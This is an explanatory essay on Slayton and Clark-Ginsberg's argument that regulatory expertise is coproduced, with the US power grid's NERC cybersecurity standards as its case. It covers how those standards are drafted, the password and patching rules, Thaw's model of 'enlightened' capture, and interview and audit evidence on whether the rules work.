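# Slayton and Clark-Ginsberg on coproduced expertise: who writes the security rules for the power grid, and what that means for AI safety standards

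## What is the article about, and how are the power grid's security rules made?

*Beyond regulatory capture* is a 2018 article by Rebecca Slayton and Aaron Clark-Ginsberg about the expert knowledge that governments need in order to regulate dangerous industries. Slayton and Clark-Ginsberg argue that people develop this knowledge while they debate what the rules should be, rather than beforehand. Their example is the standards meant to protect the US power grid from cyberattack.

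Slayton studies technical expertise at Cornell University. Clark-Ginsberg came to the subject from disaster research. As a graduate student at University College Dublin, he visited ten countries in Africa, Asia and the Caribbean to review an aid organization's efforts to reduce disaster risk. He worked with Slayton while a postdoctoral scholar at Stanford University, and later moved to RAND, a policy research organization. The Critical Infrastructure Resilience Institute, at the University of Illinois, funded their project on how regulation could lower the cyber risks of critical infrastructure. In a 2019 talk for the institute, *Regulating Complex Critical Infrastructure Risks*, Clark-Ginsberg addressed a separate question, whether the grid's standards work.

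Oil production, civil aviation and nuclear power all create what Slayton and Clark-Ginsberg call public risks. These dangers are spread over many people and are often far in the future, so those who create them tend to ignore them. A utility that spends less on computer security keeps the savings, but if an intruder later causes a blackout, its customers and neighbouring utilities suffer most of the losses.

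Regulation is the usual remedy for such risks, but regulators often need knowledge that is held within the industry they regulate. An official who wants to write a rule for the control computers in a substation has to know how those computers behave, and most of the people who know work for the companies that own them. Without their help, the official may write a rule that is useless or even harmful. But relying on them risks what scholars call regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry instead of the public. The power grid is a good place to study this dilemma because US law has an industry-based body draft the rules and a federal agency approve them.

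### From voluntary guides to binding rules

Utilities coordinated long before the law required it. In 1962 they set up an informal committee that wrote voluntary operating guides for their interconnected lines. After the Northeast blackout of 1965, the Federal Power Commission, then the regulator, recommended firmer arrangements, and in 1968 the industry founded the National Electric Reliability Council. The Council published criteria for reliable operation but could not enforce them. Compliance depended on peer pressure and mutual self-interest, according to *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (First and Faugust, 2025), a history by two lawyers at the agency that now oversees the grid.

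Peer pressure had some force at the time. Macey, Welton and Wiseman (2024) explain in *Grid Reliability in the Electric Era* that utilities were then regulated monopolies, which could recover the cost of reliability from their customers, with a return on top. Utilities also had good reason to watch one another, since a neighbor's failure could cascade into their own territory. Competition weakened this arrangement in the 1990s. In 1997 a Council panel recommended turning the Council into a body with the power to enforce mandatory standards under federal oversight. The design borrowed heavily from the securities industry, where stock exchanges and dealers' associations act as self-regulatory organizations (SROs). An SRO is a private industry body that writes and enforces binding rules for its members under a government agency's supervision.

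The Council led the drafting of the necessary legislation, and in February 1999 its board approved a text that a broad coalition of industry groups supported. Several bills in Congress included this text, but none passed. In August 2003, a blackout cut off power to more than 50 million people in eight US states and parts of Canada and caused about $10 billion in losses. Investigators found that violations of the voluntary standards had contributed directly to the blackout. In August 2005, Congress passed the Energy Policy Act, which added section 215 to the Federal Power Act. That section determines who writes the industry's rules, and Congress took it almost word for word from the industry's text, as First and Faugust acknowledge.

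Section 215 allows the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the US agency that until then had mainly regulated energy markets, to certify a single organization to develop and enforce reliability standards. In 2006 FERC certified the Council's successor, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). NERC is a nonprofit, and Congress specified that it is not a US government agency. To be certified under Title 16 of the U.S. Code, NERC must be independent of the companies that use, own and operate the grid, but it must also give them fair representation in the choice of its directors and keep a balance of interests in its committees.

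Congress named cybersecurity in its definition of a reliability standard, so NERC's remit included it from the beginning. Congress limited the standards to the bulk-power system, which means generation and long-distance transmission. They exclude local distribution and all of Alaska and Hawaii. Neither NERC nor FERC may use them to order the construction of new power plants or lines.

In 2008 FERC approved the first mandatory Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, NERC's rules for the grid's cyber and physical security. In the same order it told NERC to make 106 changes to them.

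### The making of a standard

NERC's *Standard Processes Manual* (2023) describes the steps a standard goes through within the organization. In November 2023, FERC approved revisions to NERC's rules for developing standards, according to NERC's list of regulatory filings.

Anyone can request a standard, including utilities, private individuals and NERC's own staff. The request describes the project's scope and its benefit for reliability. A request for a new standard should also include a technical justification that discusses costs and alternatives. An elected Standards Committee can accept the request, return it for more work, postpone it or reject it. The committee must explain a rejection in writing.

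The Standards Committee then appoints a team of industry experts to write the draft. NERC's staff give legal, compliance and editorial help but have no vote on the team. The experts have final authority over the technical details. The committee can reject their draft or disband the team, but it may not tell them to change the technical content. This rule is closely relevant to Slayton and Clark-Ginsberg's subject because it lets people from the industry make the first judgement of how much protection the industry must provide.

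The draft next goes out for at least 45 days of public comment. Registered voters may join the pool for that particular standard, and they cast their ballots in the last ten days. At least 75 per cent of the pool must respond, and two thirds of the vote must favour the draft. NERC does not simply count heads, however. It sorts the voters into segments of the industry, electricity users included, and works out the share of yes votes in each segment. A segment with ten or more voters has a weight of 1, and a smaller segment has a weight of one tenth per voter. The result is:

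weighted approval = sum of (weight × share in favour) ÷ sum of weights

Suppose 60 of 100 voters in one segment favour a draft, as do 18 of 20 in another and all 4 in a third. The segments contribute 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4, for a total of 1.9 out of a possible 2.4, or 79 per cent, so the draft passes. On a plain count it would have 82 of 124 votes, or 66 per cent, and would narrowly fail. The formula stops the largest group from outvoting the rest, but it doesn't help interests that never register to vote.

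Before the final ballot, a no vote counts only if the voter gives a reason. The drafters must answer the comments in writing before they finish, and they may revise the draft and hold another ballot as often as they need. Once the draft passes its final ballot, NERC's board of trustees decides whether to adopt it, and NERC files it with FERC.

FERC may approve the standard if it finds it just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory or preferential, and in the public interest. If FERC disapproves of any part, it must send the standard back to NERC. It may also order NERC to submit a standard on a specific matter and set a deadline, but it may not write the text itself. Congress told FERC to give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise, except on how a standard affects competition. FERC has never read this as a presumption in NERC's favour. In its view, NERC has to explain its technical reasoning,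 and FERC can't give weight to reasoning that NERC hasn't explained.

FERC can formally approve or reject a standard, or ask for another one. In practice it has combined these powers, approving a standard, which then takes effect, while ordering NERC to improve it. First and Faugust count only seven outright refusals since 2006: three of standards, three of interpretations and one of a definition. But between January 2007 and March 2016, FERC issued 819 directives about standards. Companies protested that such detailed instructions ignored the due weight that Congress had promised to NERC's expertise. FERC, in turn, complained that NERC took almost two years on average to produce a standard.

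Industry voters had delayed a change ordered by FERC when they voted it down, so in 2010 FERC told NERC to make sure that a ballot could not block a federal directive. Under the rule that followed, NERC's board can return an unresponsive draft with instructions. It can also call a technical conference and hold a new vote, in which 60 per cent approval is enough, or have the Standards Committee or NERC's management prepare a draft that complies. The board first used these powers in 2024, after a standard on how wind, solar and similar plants must ride out disturbances had failed several ballots. It used them again in 2025 for rules on cold weather. Industry voters can therefore still strongly resist what FERC wants, but since 2011 they have not been able to block it outright.

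FERC still uses its power to order standards. In July 2026, it directed NERC to file mandatory standards for data centres and other large computing sites (Patel, 2026, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards for Data Center and Other Computational Loads*). These standards cover reliable operation and are not part of the CIP family. By mid-October, the proposed rules had passed their final industry ballot and needed only approval from NERC's board and FERC (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). They would apply to computing loads of 50 megawatts or more on high-voltage connections.

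Once a standard is in force, six regional organizations do most of the checking for NERC. They audit companies, make spot checks and receive reports from companies that find their own violations. NERC may impose a penalty after giving notice and an opportunity for a hearing. It must file the penalty with FERC, and the penalty cannot take effect for at least 31 days. FERC can review it at the company's request or on its own initiative, and can uphold it, change it or set it aside. FERC can also investigate and punish violations independently. In 2025 it set the maximum penalty at $1,584,648 per violation per day, while the maximum in NERC's 2021 guidelines is $1,291,894. Congress requires any penalty to bear a reasonable relation to the seriousness of the violation and to take account of the company's efforts to correct it.

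NERC is now rewriting the procedure to speed it up. Its board accepted a task force's recommendations in February 2026, and staff collected comments on the necessary rule changes in May and June, according to *NERC's MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation* (Mitchell, 2026). The plan would replace the large pool that forms for each ballot with a body of around 24 members, according to *How Will the Modernization of Standards Processes and Procedures Affect Standards Development?* by Curry, a specialist at a company that serves power plants. Some utilities fear that rushed standards will soon need revision and that fewer utilities will have a say. FERC would have to approve the new rules.

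### What the standards cover

There are now fourteen CIP standards, numbered CIP-002 to CIP-015, according to *The Challenges and Opportunities with Cybersecurity Regulations* (Sahin, Sahin and colleagues, 2025). CIP-002 requires a utility to identify its critical computer systems and sort them into categories. CIP-005 covers the boundary around those systems and who may connect to them from outside. CIP-007 requires utilities to install security updates, protect devices against malicious software and keep logs of what happens on them. Other standards cover staff training, incident response and the risks from purchased equipment, and CIP-014 covers physical attacks. NERC revises the standards as the technology changes. In March, FERC (2026) issued a rule on revisions for virtualization, the practice of running several simulated computers on one physical machine.

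A bank's security staff would recognise most of this, but power companies also have computers that do a different job from a bank's. Information technology (IT) is office and network computing, where security work centres on protecting data and on patching, which means frequently installing updates to fix newly found security flaws. Operational technology (OT) consists of computers that control physical equipment such as breakers and turbines, and here safety and continuous operation come first. Restarting an office laptop for an update takes a few minutes, but restarting the controller of a running turbine may mean taking the turbine out of service, and a faulty update could trip a breaker or leave an operator without readings. Because OT controls equipment, an intruder can also use it to do physical damage. Security specialists and power engineers therefore bring different skills and priorities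 to the same machine, and could disagree even about a rule on passwords.

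## What does it mean to say that expertise is coproduced, and what does talk of capture miss?

Slayton and Clark-Ginsberg's argument in *Beyond regulatory capture* has three steps:

1. Most studies of regulatory capture treat expertise as exogenous, meaning that people form it outside the political process and then bring it in. Such knowledge could in principle be neutral, like a measurement of how much current a line can carry. Politics would matter only when someone uses the knowledge or withholds it.
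2. Scholars in science and technology studies, the field that examines how societies make and use technical knowledge, see expertise differently. They regard it as value-laden, because experts have to decide what is worth protecting and at what cost. They also regard it as relational, because it depends on dealings between experts and other people, and as endogenous, because it takes shape within the political process.
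3. Anyone who studies regulation therefore has to ask how some knowledge came to count as expert knowledge, as well as whose interests won.

Slayton later edited a collection of essays with Lilly Muller of King's College London, and its introduction explains what they mean by "relational". Slayton, Muller and colleagues (2024), in *The Practices and Politics of Cybersecurity Expertise*, treat expertise less as a skill that someone possesses than as a relationship between experts, non-experts and the things experts claim to know about. Experts gain authority by persuading powerful people that they have special knowledge. An engineer who has run a substation for thirty years may know exactly what an intruder could do there, but that knowledge will have little influence on the rules until an employer or a regulator accepts it as knowledge about security.

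### The source of the idea

Sheila Jasanoff gives the standard account of coproduction in *States of Knowledge* (2004), where she argues that people's ways of knowing the world are inseparable from the ways they choose to live in it. A society can't function without knowledge, and knowledge can't last without institutions, instruments and shared habits. She rejects both the view that science simply mirrors nature and the view that it simply reflects political interests.

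One case in her book concerns the African elephant. Conservationists had classed it as endangered everywhere, but it came to be seen as more at risk in some places than in others, and as an animal that people could manage more loosely. The way people described the elephant and the way they governed it changed together.

Jasanoff lists four things that people commonly make through coproduction: identities, institutions, discourses and representations. In the power grid, the OT security specialist is a new professional identity, and NERC's drafting teams are part of an institution. Talk of "critical" computer systems belongs to a new discourse, and a utility's list of its systems by category is a representation of the grid.

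Jasanoff calls coproduction an idiom, a way of interpreting events rather than a theory that predicts them, and writes that it "begs for illustration rather than proof". As a result, it is hard to imagine a finding that would show a set of rules was not coproduced, so the idea has to be justified by what it reveals that other approaches overlook.

Slayton and Clark-Ginsberg make two proposals on this basis. The first is to broaden the study of capture to include how expert knowledge is made, a process that is uncertain and depends on historical accident. A scholar who accepted this proposal could still conclude that an industry had captured its regulator, but would start the investigation earlier, when people were still deciding what counted as a threat or a safeguard.

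They also want to depart further from the idea of capture, by studying how groups with different ways of life and different ideas of what counts as knowledge come to terms with one another. Two groups may both want a safe grid and still disagree about the rules, because they have learned to recognise danger in different ways. If we ask which group won, we miss much of what they disagreed about.

### Passwords and audit logs

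Office computers normally have strong passwords and audit logs. The password keeps strangers out, and the computer locks the account after several wrong guesses. The log records who signed in and what they changed, so investigators can reconstruct an intrusion. An IT security specialist who found a computer with neither would report that as a fault.

Some old control equipment can't support these measures. Many devices have little memory and very simple software, and some can't store a long password or keep a log. A utility would have to replace them, and the lost production and capital cost can be prohibitive, as Slayton and Clare Stevens of the University of Portsmouth point out in their essay for the 2024 collection.

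The measures can also be dangerous. Suppose a fault is spreading and an operator has a few minutes to open a breaker. If she mistypes her password under pressure and the computer locks her out, the lockout may help cause a blackout. For most of the twentieth century, companies kept control computers behind locked doors and tall fences. Slayton and Stevens note that the lack of a password could count as a safety feature there, because nobody would be locked out in an emergency.

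Each side was partly right. The engineers were right about the lockout, but they relied on doors and fences to protect computers that companies had begun connecting to wider networks so that staff could reach them remotely. In 2015 and 2016, Russian hackers shut down sections of Ukraine's power grid. Although the IT specialists were right about intruders, they had learned about passwords in offices, where locking someone out of a computer for ten minutes does little harm.

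A workable rule had to draw on both kinds of experience. The version of CIP-007 that took effect in 2016 requires passwords of at least eight characters, or as many as the device supports if that is fewer. After repeated wrong guesses, a utility can have the system alert security staff to a possible intruder instead of blocking further attempts, which could shut out the operator. Logging requirements likewise depend on what the utility's equipment can record.

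### Patching

Passwords are a fairly easy case, because an alert gives each side most of what it wants. Patching is harder. According to Slayton and Stevens, owners expect industrial control systems to last 25 to 125 years, and most IT products to last three to five. The 125-year figure can only be an expectation, since no digital computer is anywhere near that old. But even a control system that lasts 25 years will outlive five to eight generations of IT products.

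Frequent patching is partly a result of how software companies make their money, though to an IT specialist it looks like neutral good practice. Companies that capture a market early gain a lasting advantage, so they have a strong incentive to sell insecure products and patch them later.

In control systems, where a patch can have dangerous side effects, companies have traditionally scheduled maintenance months or years in advance. But waiting that long to fix a known flaw gives intruders time to exploit it.

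The 2016 version of CIP-007 deals with this conflict by setting a deadline for a decision. At least once every 35 days, a utility must check which new security patches apply to its systems. It then has another 35 days to install each one or write a plan for reducing the risk in some other way. To choose well, the utility has to judge whether a relay with a known flaw, shielded from outside connections, is safer than a patched relay whose new software nobody has tested. Neither office security staff nor substation staff can learn to make that judgement from their own work alone. People in the new field of OT security had to invent ways to make it, along with test methods, job descriptions and a vocabulary that both groups could use.

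More than a decade after FERC approved the first CIP standards, OT security had yet to settle its norms, standards and career paths. Michalec, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) concluded this in *Industry Responses to the European Directive on Security of Network and Information*, after interviewing 30 practitioners in the United Kingdom about the first Europe-wide law on the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. They also wanted better evidence for common beliefs they heard, such as that separating a system from other networks makes it secure, or that the same solutions work in every industry.

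The researchers recruited 27 of the 30 interviewees at industry events or through mutual contacts, so the sample leans towards well-connected people. It is also British, and American utilities had been subject to binding rules for longer. Still, if well-connected specialists lacked settled standards in 2020, American regulators probably had no finished body of expertise to draw on in 2008. This supports Slayton and Clark-Ginsberg's claim that people had to create the expertise while writing the rules.

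### From writing standards to everyday work

In their 2024 essay, Slayton and Stevens turn from the standards to the people who have to protect the equipment every day. Citing the earlier article, they write that engineers and regulators have spent about 25 years trying to develop shared practices and that significant tensions remain.

Slayton and Clark-Ginsberg object to the popular remedy of having managers merge the "cultures" of IT and OT from the top down. They argue that culture grows out of the way people work, so managers can't use it as a tool. Talk of culture also tends to hide differences in power and interest within a company, and to shift blame onto workers for problems that others created.

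Slayton and Stevens would rather have researchers observe how specialists draw boundaries around their own fields, which sociologists call boundary-work. An engineer might insist, for example, that a malfunction is a matter for engineers and not for the security team. Researchers could also look for boundary objects, things that mean something different to each group but are stable enough for both to use. A network diagram could be one if an engineer reads it as a map of the process and a security analyst reads it as a map of ways to break in.

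This programme is more practical than the 2018 argument and gives more attention to conflict inside companies. But it is a proposal for research, and Slayton and Stevens do not give a case in which studying work from the bottom up led to safer equipment.

### Does the argument excuse capture?

A sceptic could say that coproduction is a flattering name for an industry getting its way. The password rule shows why this objection is serious. The phrase "as many as the device supports" may reflect a sound understanding of old equipment, but it also saves a utility the cost of replacing a device that accepts only four characters.

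Broadening the study of capture helps here because researchers would examine how the drafters chose those words. They could find out who told the drafters that the equipment could not change, whether anyone outside the industry checked, and which stricter versions the drafters dropped. The objection applies more strongly to the proposal to go beyond capture. If scholars describe every dispute as a meeting of two ways of life, they may mistake a company's wish to save money for part of its engineering culture.

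Slayton's own work takes money into account. Slayton and Clark-Ginsberg start from the fact that those who create public risks tend to neglect them, and Slayton and Stevens write that the main goal of investor-owned utilities is profit. In practice, interests and joint expertise are hard to separate. *Reconfiguring governance* (Michalec, Milyaeva and Rashid, 2022) studies how the European law affected the water industry. In a briefing for policymakers on the same research, Michalec and colleagues describe regulators, lawyers, managers, water engineers and IT specialists working out together what the law meant, each seeking to advance their own priorities.

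Jasanoff reports that scholars in her field have been accused of moral relativism, and of deferring to those in power, when they did not ask how some groups keep power for so long. She thinks coproduction partly answers these accusations, because it treats dominance as something people made and could remake. This gives researchers a reason to investigate how an industry became dominant, but not a standard for judging the rules the industry helped to write.

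Scholars of capture can fairly reply that they already take expertise into account. Georgetown Law's *Democracy and Industry Capture of the Executive*, for example, includes industry's monopoly on technical expertise among the means of capture. But a monopoly implies that the expertise already exists and that the industry controls it, so the natural remedy would be for regulators to hire their own experts. In OT security, much of the expertise was still being formed, so there was little for anyone to hire. The utilities controlled the equipment and the people who knew it best, which gave them a large advantage in forming the new expertise.

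The concept of coproduction therefore adds something to the study of capture, but by itself it can't distinguish a sound standard from a useless one, since both would result from coproduction. Telling them apart requires a measure of what the rules are supposed to achieve.

### Thaw's alternative

In *Enlightened Regulatory Capture*, the legal scholar David Thaw (2014) proposes such a measure for health data. He keeps the idea of capture and accepts that it usually harms the public, but argues that a legislature can give an industry control over a rule in a way that benefits the public.

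Thaw's example is the Security Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996. Congress told the Secretary of Health and Human Services to rely on the recommendations of an advisory committee, most of whose members came from private industry. The seven-member subcommittee that did the detailed work had four members from industry and three independent experts, mostly university faculty. It began work in January 1997, and the department issued the final rule in February 2003, after about 2,350 public comments. In Thaw's view, the industry members helped write a strong rule even though it would cost their own organizations more.

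Thaw identifies five conditions that made this possible:

- The law obliged the department to use the committee's work, so the members took it seriously.
- The members expected their industry to suffer if they failed, partly because the states would go on writing inconsistent rules.
- A majority could act, so no single member could hold out for the weakest text.
- The law required experts who were less dependent on the industry, such as tenured professors.
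- The members had reasons to take part besides their employers' interests, including the prestige of an old and respected committee.

The voting rule and the independent experts reinforced each other. Industry could have outvoted the experts by four to three, but everyone would have noticed, and Thaw thinks the Secretary could then have lawfully departed from the recommendation.

Thaw cites his own earlier study as evidence that the rule worked. It found that health organizations were nearly four times more effective at preventing data breaches than industries that only had to notify people of breaches. But the industries compared differ in many ways besides their rules, so the study can't show that the make-up of the committee caused the difference.

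Thaw's evidence about motives is weaker. He relies on public statements, including testimony that an insurer's director of information security gave on his company's behalf. He also found in interviews that security chiefs at health organizations supported their rule more than those in other industries did theirs. They might support it because it is good, but they might equally support it because it is easy to follow, as it lets each organization design its own compliance plan.

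Thaw limits how far his lesson applies. Health organizations exchange records, so poor security at one can expose the patients of another, and all of them gain if everyone must meet a high standard. He would expect companies to show less public spirit in an industry without such connections. The power grid has such connections, but NERC's drafting procedure has no obvious counterpart to the three independent seats.

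Thaw disagrees with Slayton and Clark-Ginsberg most deeply about what expertise is. He writes that the committee members contributed their expertise and set aside their private agendas, as if the two were separable. He also treats privacy as a question of values, and security as the objective task of carrying out decisions about privacy.

The locked-out operator is a counterexample, because whoever chooses between a lockout and an alert has to decide which danger matters more. The same choice arises in health care, where the Security Rule covers the availability of data as well as its secrecy, and a doctor may need a patient's record in an emergency. Slayton and Clark-Ginsberg have the better argument on this point.

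However, the correction doesn't necessarily invalidate Thaw's conditions. If security always involves choices about values, independent experts can't settle those choices by being neutral, but they can still make industry members explain and defend their choices to people who do not work for the industry.

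## Have rules written with industry made the grid more secure, and whom do they serve?

In a follow-up project at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), Slayton and Clark-Ginsberg asked whether the CIP standards have made the grid harder to attack, as intended. CISAC's *Regulation and Power Grid Resilience* reports that people in the field disagreed. Some thought the standards had made utilities more aware of cyber risk and brought in money to reduce it, while others saw an expensive box-ticking exercise that drew attention away from real security. The researchers invited technical experts, compliance officers and regulators to give interviews or answer a survey, and promised to keep their names and employers confidential.

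Clark-Ginsberg reported in his 2019 talk that the standards had reduced many cyber risks, but not all, and may at times have made some worse. He still thought imperfect regulation could help complex industries manage their risks better. Interviews and surveys can gather informed opinion from people who know the equipment, but they can't show how many intrusions the standards prevented. Many of these people also have a stake in the answer, since some earn their living from compliance and others pay for it.

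### How a security rule can add to the danger

A rule can backfire when companies find it cheaper to avoid than to obey. Ladendorff (2014), in *The Effect of North American Electric Reliability Corporation Critical Infrastructure Protection Standards*, interviewed specialists who had implemented the standards. They generally thought that the grid had become more reliable and that the threat of fines had influenced how companies applied the standards. But they also said that companies had removed equipment from their facilities to avoid the requirements and the expense. If that equipment helped operators monitor or control distant sites, removing it may have done the grid more harm than good.

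The cost of complying with a rule can also close plants the grid needs. A member of a drafting team gave Sahin and colleagues the example of black-start generators, small plants that can start without power from the grid and so help restore it after a blackout. He said the cost of meeting the full standards would put these plants out of business. Losing them would make it harder to restore power after a cyberattack, the threat the standards are meant to address.

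Exempting such equipment has its own dangers. Besides local distribution, the standards exempt many smaller facilities and devices that communicate over older serial links. Control Global's *The NERC CIPs continue to expose the grid to significant cyber vulnerabilities* (2016), a critical commentary, argues that many utilities took these exemptions as permission to ignore the security of everything the standards didn't cover.

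Detailed rules also go out of date. Security specialists now often prefer a long passphrase of ordinary words to a short, complicated password. But CIP-007 requires at least three types of character, so a utility can't use such a passphrase, as one former auditor complained to Sahin and colleagues.

Harsh enforcement may also discourage honesty. Another interviewee said that when auditors punish small lapses, people want to hide what they are doing. Eight interviewees said that utilities hesitate to report incidents promptly because they don't trust the agencies that would receive the reports.

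These accounts all come from practitioners or critics, and none shows how often the standards backfired. But they make Clark-Ginsberg's finding easier to believe, because each describes an ordinary response to cost or punishment.

### What people who work with the standards report

Sahin and colleagues give the most detailed account of how the standards work in practice. Between May and July 2024, they interviewed 22 people in the United States for about an hour each. Most had held more than one role: 19 had applied the standards, 11 had helped to draft them, 10 had worked as consultants and 8 as auditors. On average they had 15 years' experience with the standards.

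The researchers asked open-ended questions, mainly about difficulties, so their counts show how many people raised a problem. Others might have agreed if asked directly.

All 22 participants thought the standards were important and gave the industry a baseline of security. Nineteen described most of the standards as very prescriptive, and 18 said that such detailed instructions don't suit every utility. One example was the patching rule, which requires a check every 35 days. Software companies often don't say which updates fix security flaws, so utility staff have to sort through all of them for each check and document the result. A participant who had held all four roles called this probably the biggest waste of time in the standards.

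Some newer standards set a goal and let the utility decide how to reach it. CIP-013, for example, requires a plan for managing the risks of purchased equipment but gives few details of what the plan should contain. Fourteen participants said this freedom caused its own problems. Large utilities have specialists who can design a plan, while small ones often want NERC to tell them exactly what to do, so the same standard can be too rigid for some companies and too vague for others.

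Every participant said that preparing for an audit takes a lot of time. One knew of a company that had spent about 2,000 hours gathering evidence, roughly a year's work for one person. Sixteen said that some utilities take staff away from operations and maintenance to prepare, and ten thought the effort was out of proportion to its security value. Nine described audit rehearsals. One consultant plays a hostile auditor and then an overly friendly one, to teach staff what not to say.

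A utility can also do nearly everything right and still break the rules. Fourteen participants said the standards allow no deviation, so a company that handles 99.9 per cent of its patches correctly must report the rest as violations.

The audits are uneven because some auditors look for any violation they can find, while others try to help the utility solve its problems. Sixteen participants said that some auditors come from IT and know too little about operational technology, so the utility has to spend part of the audit teaching them.

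In their review of earlier research, Sahin and colleagues cite Slayton and Clark-Ginsberg's 2018 article for the view that regulators and industry helped to bridge the divide between IT and OT by working on the standards together, although tensions remain. Their own interviews suggest that the divide is only partly bridged. People who spend years drafting a rule together may learn to understand one another, but an auditor who arrives later with a background in office IT hasn't shared that experience. In Britain, too, Michalec and colleagues found that practitioners interpreted the European law in different ways.

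Seventeen participants considered fines essential, and 12 thought the present penalties too weak to make companies comply, so these complaints seem to be more than an industry asking for lighter rules. However, the sample leans towards people who have to apply the standards, and the researchers found many of them through professional networks. Sahin and colleagues describe their findings as illustrative, and they didn't measure whether the utilities were secure.

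### What the audits can show

Auditors can inspect what a company has done instead of asking for its opinion. FERC's staff lead some audits each year, and on 13 October 2026 they published the lessons from the latest round. According to *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, a summary by the consultant Ampyx Cyber, staff found that most of what the audited companies had in place met the mandatory requirements, but they also identified possible violations and remaining security risks.

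The first problem was that several new solar, wind and battery plants were selling power, and were large enough for the standards to apply, before their owners had assessed the plants' computer systems under CIP-002. Some owners hadn't registered with NERC. They had misunderstood when a plant that opens in phases counts as in commercial operation, and some planned to wait until every phase was complete. One company operated above the threshold for more than a year before it registered.

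The second problem arose from how CIP-002 sorts computer systems by the harm their misuse could cause. Low-impact systems have to meet the fewest requirements. The auditors found outside companies and affiliates that controlled several operators' power plants from a single point. Each operator had rated its own systems as low impact, but together the plants qualified as medium impact. An intruder who reached that control point could have interfered with all of them at once.

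The auditors also found artificial intelligence tools in networks that the standards cover. Companies generally controlled what these tools could reach, but in different ways.

FERC reported that most of the protections it examined in its 2021 audits met the requirements, and it reported the same in 2024. The 2025 audits reached the same conclusion, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Staff Audit Report Identifies CIP Standard Compliance Risks in FY2025* (2025). These findings are encouraging about compliance, but they come from a small number of audits whose details are not public, so outsiders can't work out a trend.

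Compliance also does not prove that the equipment is safe. Researchers at George Mason University found that an owner can meet the main federal standards and still run equipment that was never engineered to withstand an attack or a failure, according to Help Net Security's *The checklist problem behind critical infrastructure cyber safety*.

### The missing comparison

No study has compared the grid with a similar one that had no such rules, a comparison that would help show what the standards achieved. The standards apply across the whole bulk-power system, and the parts of the grid they leave out, such as local distribution, differ from it in size, equipment and attractiveness to attackers.

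Comparing the grid before and after the standards is not much better, because the threat has changed too. Ladendorff cites a count of 86 attacks on critical infrastructure computers between October 2011 and February 2012, compared with 11 in the same months a year earlier. If attacks increase, a utility may suffer more intrusions even though its defences have improved.

The reporting rules make the counts still harder to interpret. Raun (2023), in *Fiddling with the Switch*, explains that the revised incident standard, CIP-008-6, requires utilities to report attempted attacks as well as successful ones. Reports may therefore rise even if attacks do not. All 22 participants in Sahin and colleagues' study said it was unclear which incidents they had to report. One pointed out that a utility may see hundreds or thousands of attempts a day, so it could report a lot of noise or nothing at all.

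In *The effect of the NERC CIP standards on the reliability*, Idaho National Laboratory also asked whether the general belief that the standards had made the grid more secure was based on any data or only on speculation.

The nearest substitute is a comparison between industries. In *An Improvised Patchwork*, Atkins and Lawson (2021) drew on more than 40 interviews with policymakers and others to examine why US cybersecurity policy had worked better in some sectors than in others. The best predictors of success were regulatory pressure on companies and the threat that a cyberattack posed to their own operations. Competition within an industry also made a difference.

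This supports the case for binding rules, as we would expect from the idea of public risk. But the power industry has both strong regulation and a serious threat to its operations, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of its security comes from the CIP standards. Atkins and Lawson also judged success from interviews rather than a common measure of security.

### Who shapes the standards

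Even if the standards have made the grid safer, they may serve some companies better than others. Sahin and colleagues' interviews offer a rare view of the drafting teams, since half of the people interviewed had served on them.

Seventeen participants said that seeking broad agreement slows drafting. One said a standard usually takes two to four years to take effect, and five worried that the technology would have changed by then. Drafting is also slow because the drafters are volunteers with full-time jobs, and a team of 20 can struggle to find a date when enough of them are free.

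This arrangement also affects who takes part. Six participants doubted that the teams had enough expertise. One of them, who had considered joining a team but decided he couldn't spare the time, suspected that utilities often send the people they can most easily do without. If he is right, having the industry write the rules doesn't guarantee that they reflect what the industry knows.

Six participants also thought that suppliers of equipment and services had too large a share of the seats. A man who had worked on the virtualization standard said that most of his team came from such companies. Suppliers and utilities are both "industry", but their interests can differ. A supplier may gain from a rule that requires utilities to buy new equipment.

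Four participants described conflicts of interest. One drafter said some people from small utilities joined teams simply to keep low-impact systems out of a standard. Scholars of capture would expect something close to this, though the evidence is a few people's account of their colleagues' motives. The exemption may also have been reasonable, as the black-start example shows. To judge it, an outsider would need to know how much risk the exempted systems carried and what protecting them would have cost.

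Macey and colleagues' more fundamental objection is that self-regulation of the grid once rested on three conditions that no longer hold: the utilities' expertise, clear accountability, and interests that the industry shared with the public.

Expertise remains the best argument for NERC's role. Its members know a great deal about plants that run constantly and plants that start up when demand peaks. Macey and colleagues think this knowledge is less useful for a grid that runs mainly on wind and solar power, because such a grid needs batteries, flexible demand and stronger links between regions.

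Accountability has suffered because competition divided the work of the old monopolies among many companies. After the Texas blackout of February 2021, when at least 210 people died, the head of the state's utility commission resigned. In her resignation letter, she blamed gas companies, generators, network owners, local utilities, the grid operator, another regulator and the legislature. Macey and colleagues admit that responsibility may never have been as clear as the industry claimed when it lobbied for self-regulation.

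They argue that NERC's structure favours established companies. Its standards assume conventional power plants, which helps justify market rules that suit fossil fuels and disadvantage renewable energy. They recommend more direct government oversight.

Their evidence concerns the supply of power and the move to renewables, not the CIP standards. They list cybersecurity among the matters NERC has concentrated on, and one of them, Hannah Wiseman, had earlier co-written an article that discussed it as an area where NERC had innovated. Applying their verdict to the CIP standards without further evidence would be a mistake, but the same organization drafts both kinds of rule, so it is reasonable to suspect that the verdict holds for those standards too.

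Macey and colleagues contradict *Beyond regulatory capture* about what expertise is. They treat it largely as something the industry already has and that can become obsolete. Slayton and Clark-Ginsberg argue that people form expertise while they make the rules. If so, NERC's members could learn about batteries by writing standards for them, and Slayton and Clark-Ginsberg have to explain why the members have been slow to do so.

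A good explanation for the bias towards established companies is that people who develop knowledge together mostly develop what they need for their own problems, and the owners of conventional plants have taken part the longest. The two accounts are compatible on this point. An industry can influence what its regulator regards as sound engineering without anyone acting in bad faith, and the result may still favour that industry over its new competitors.

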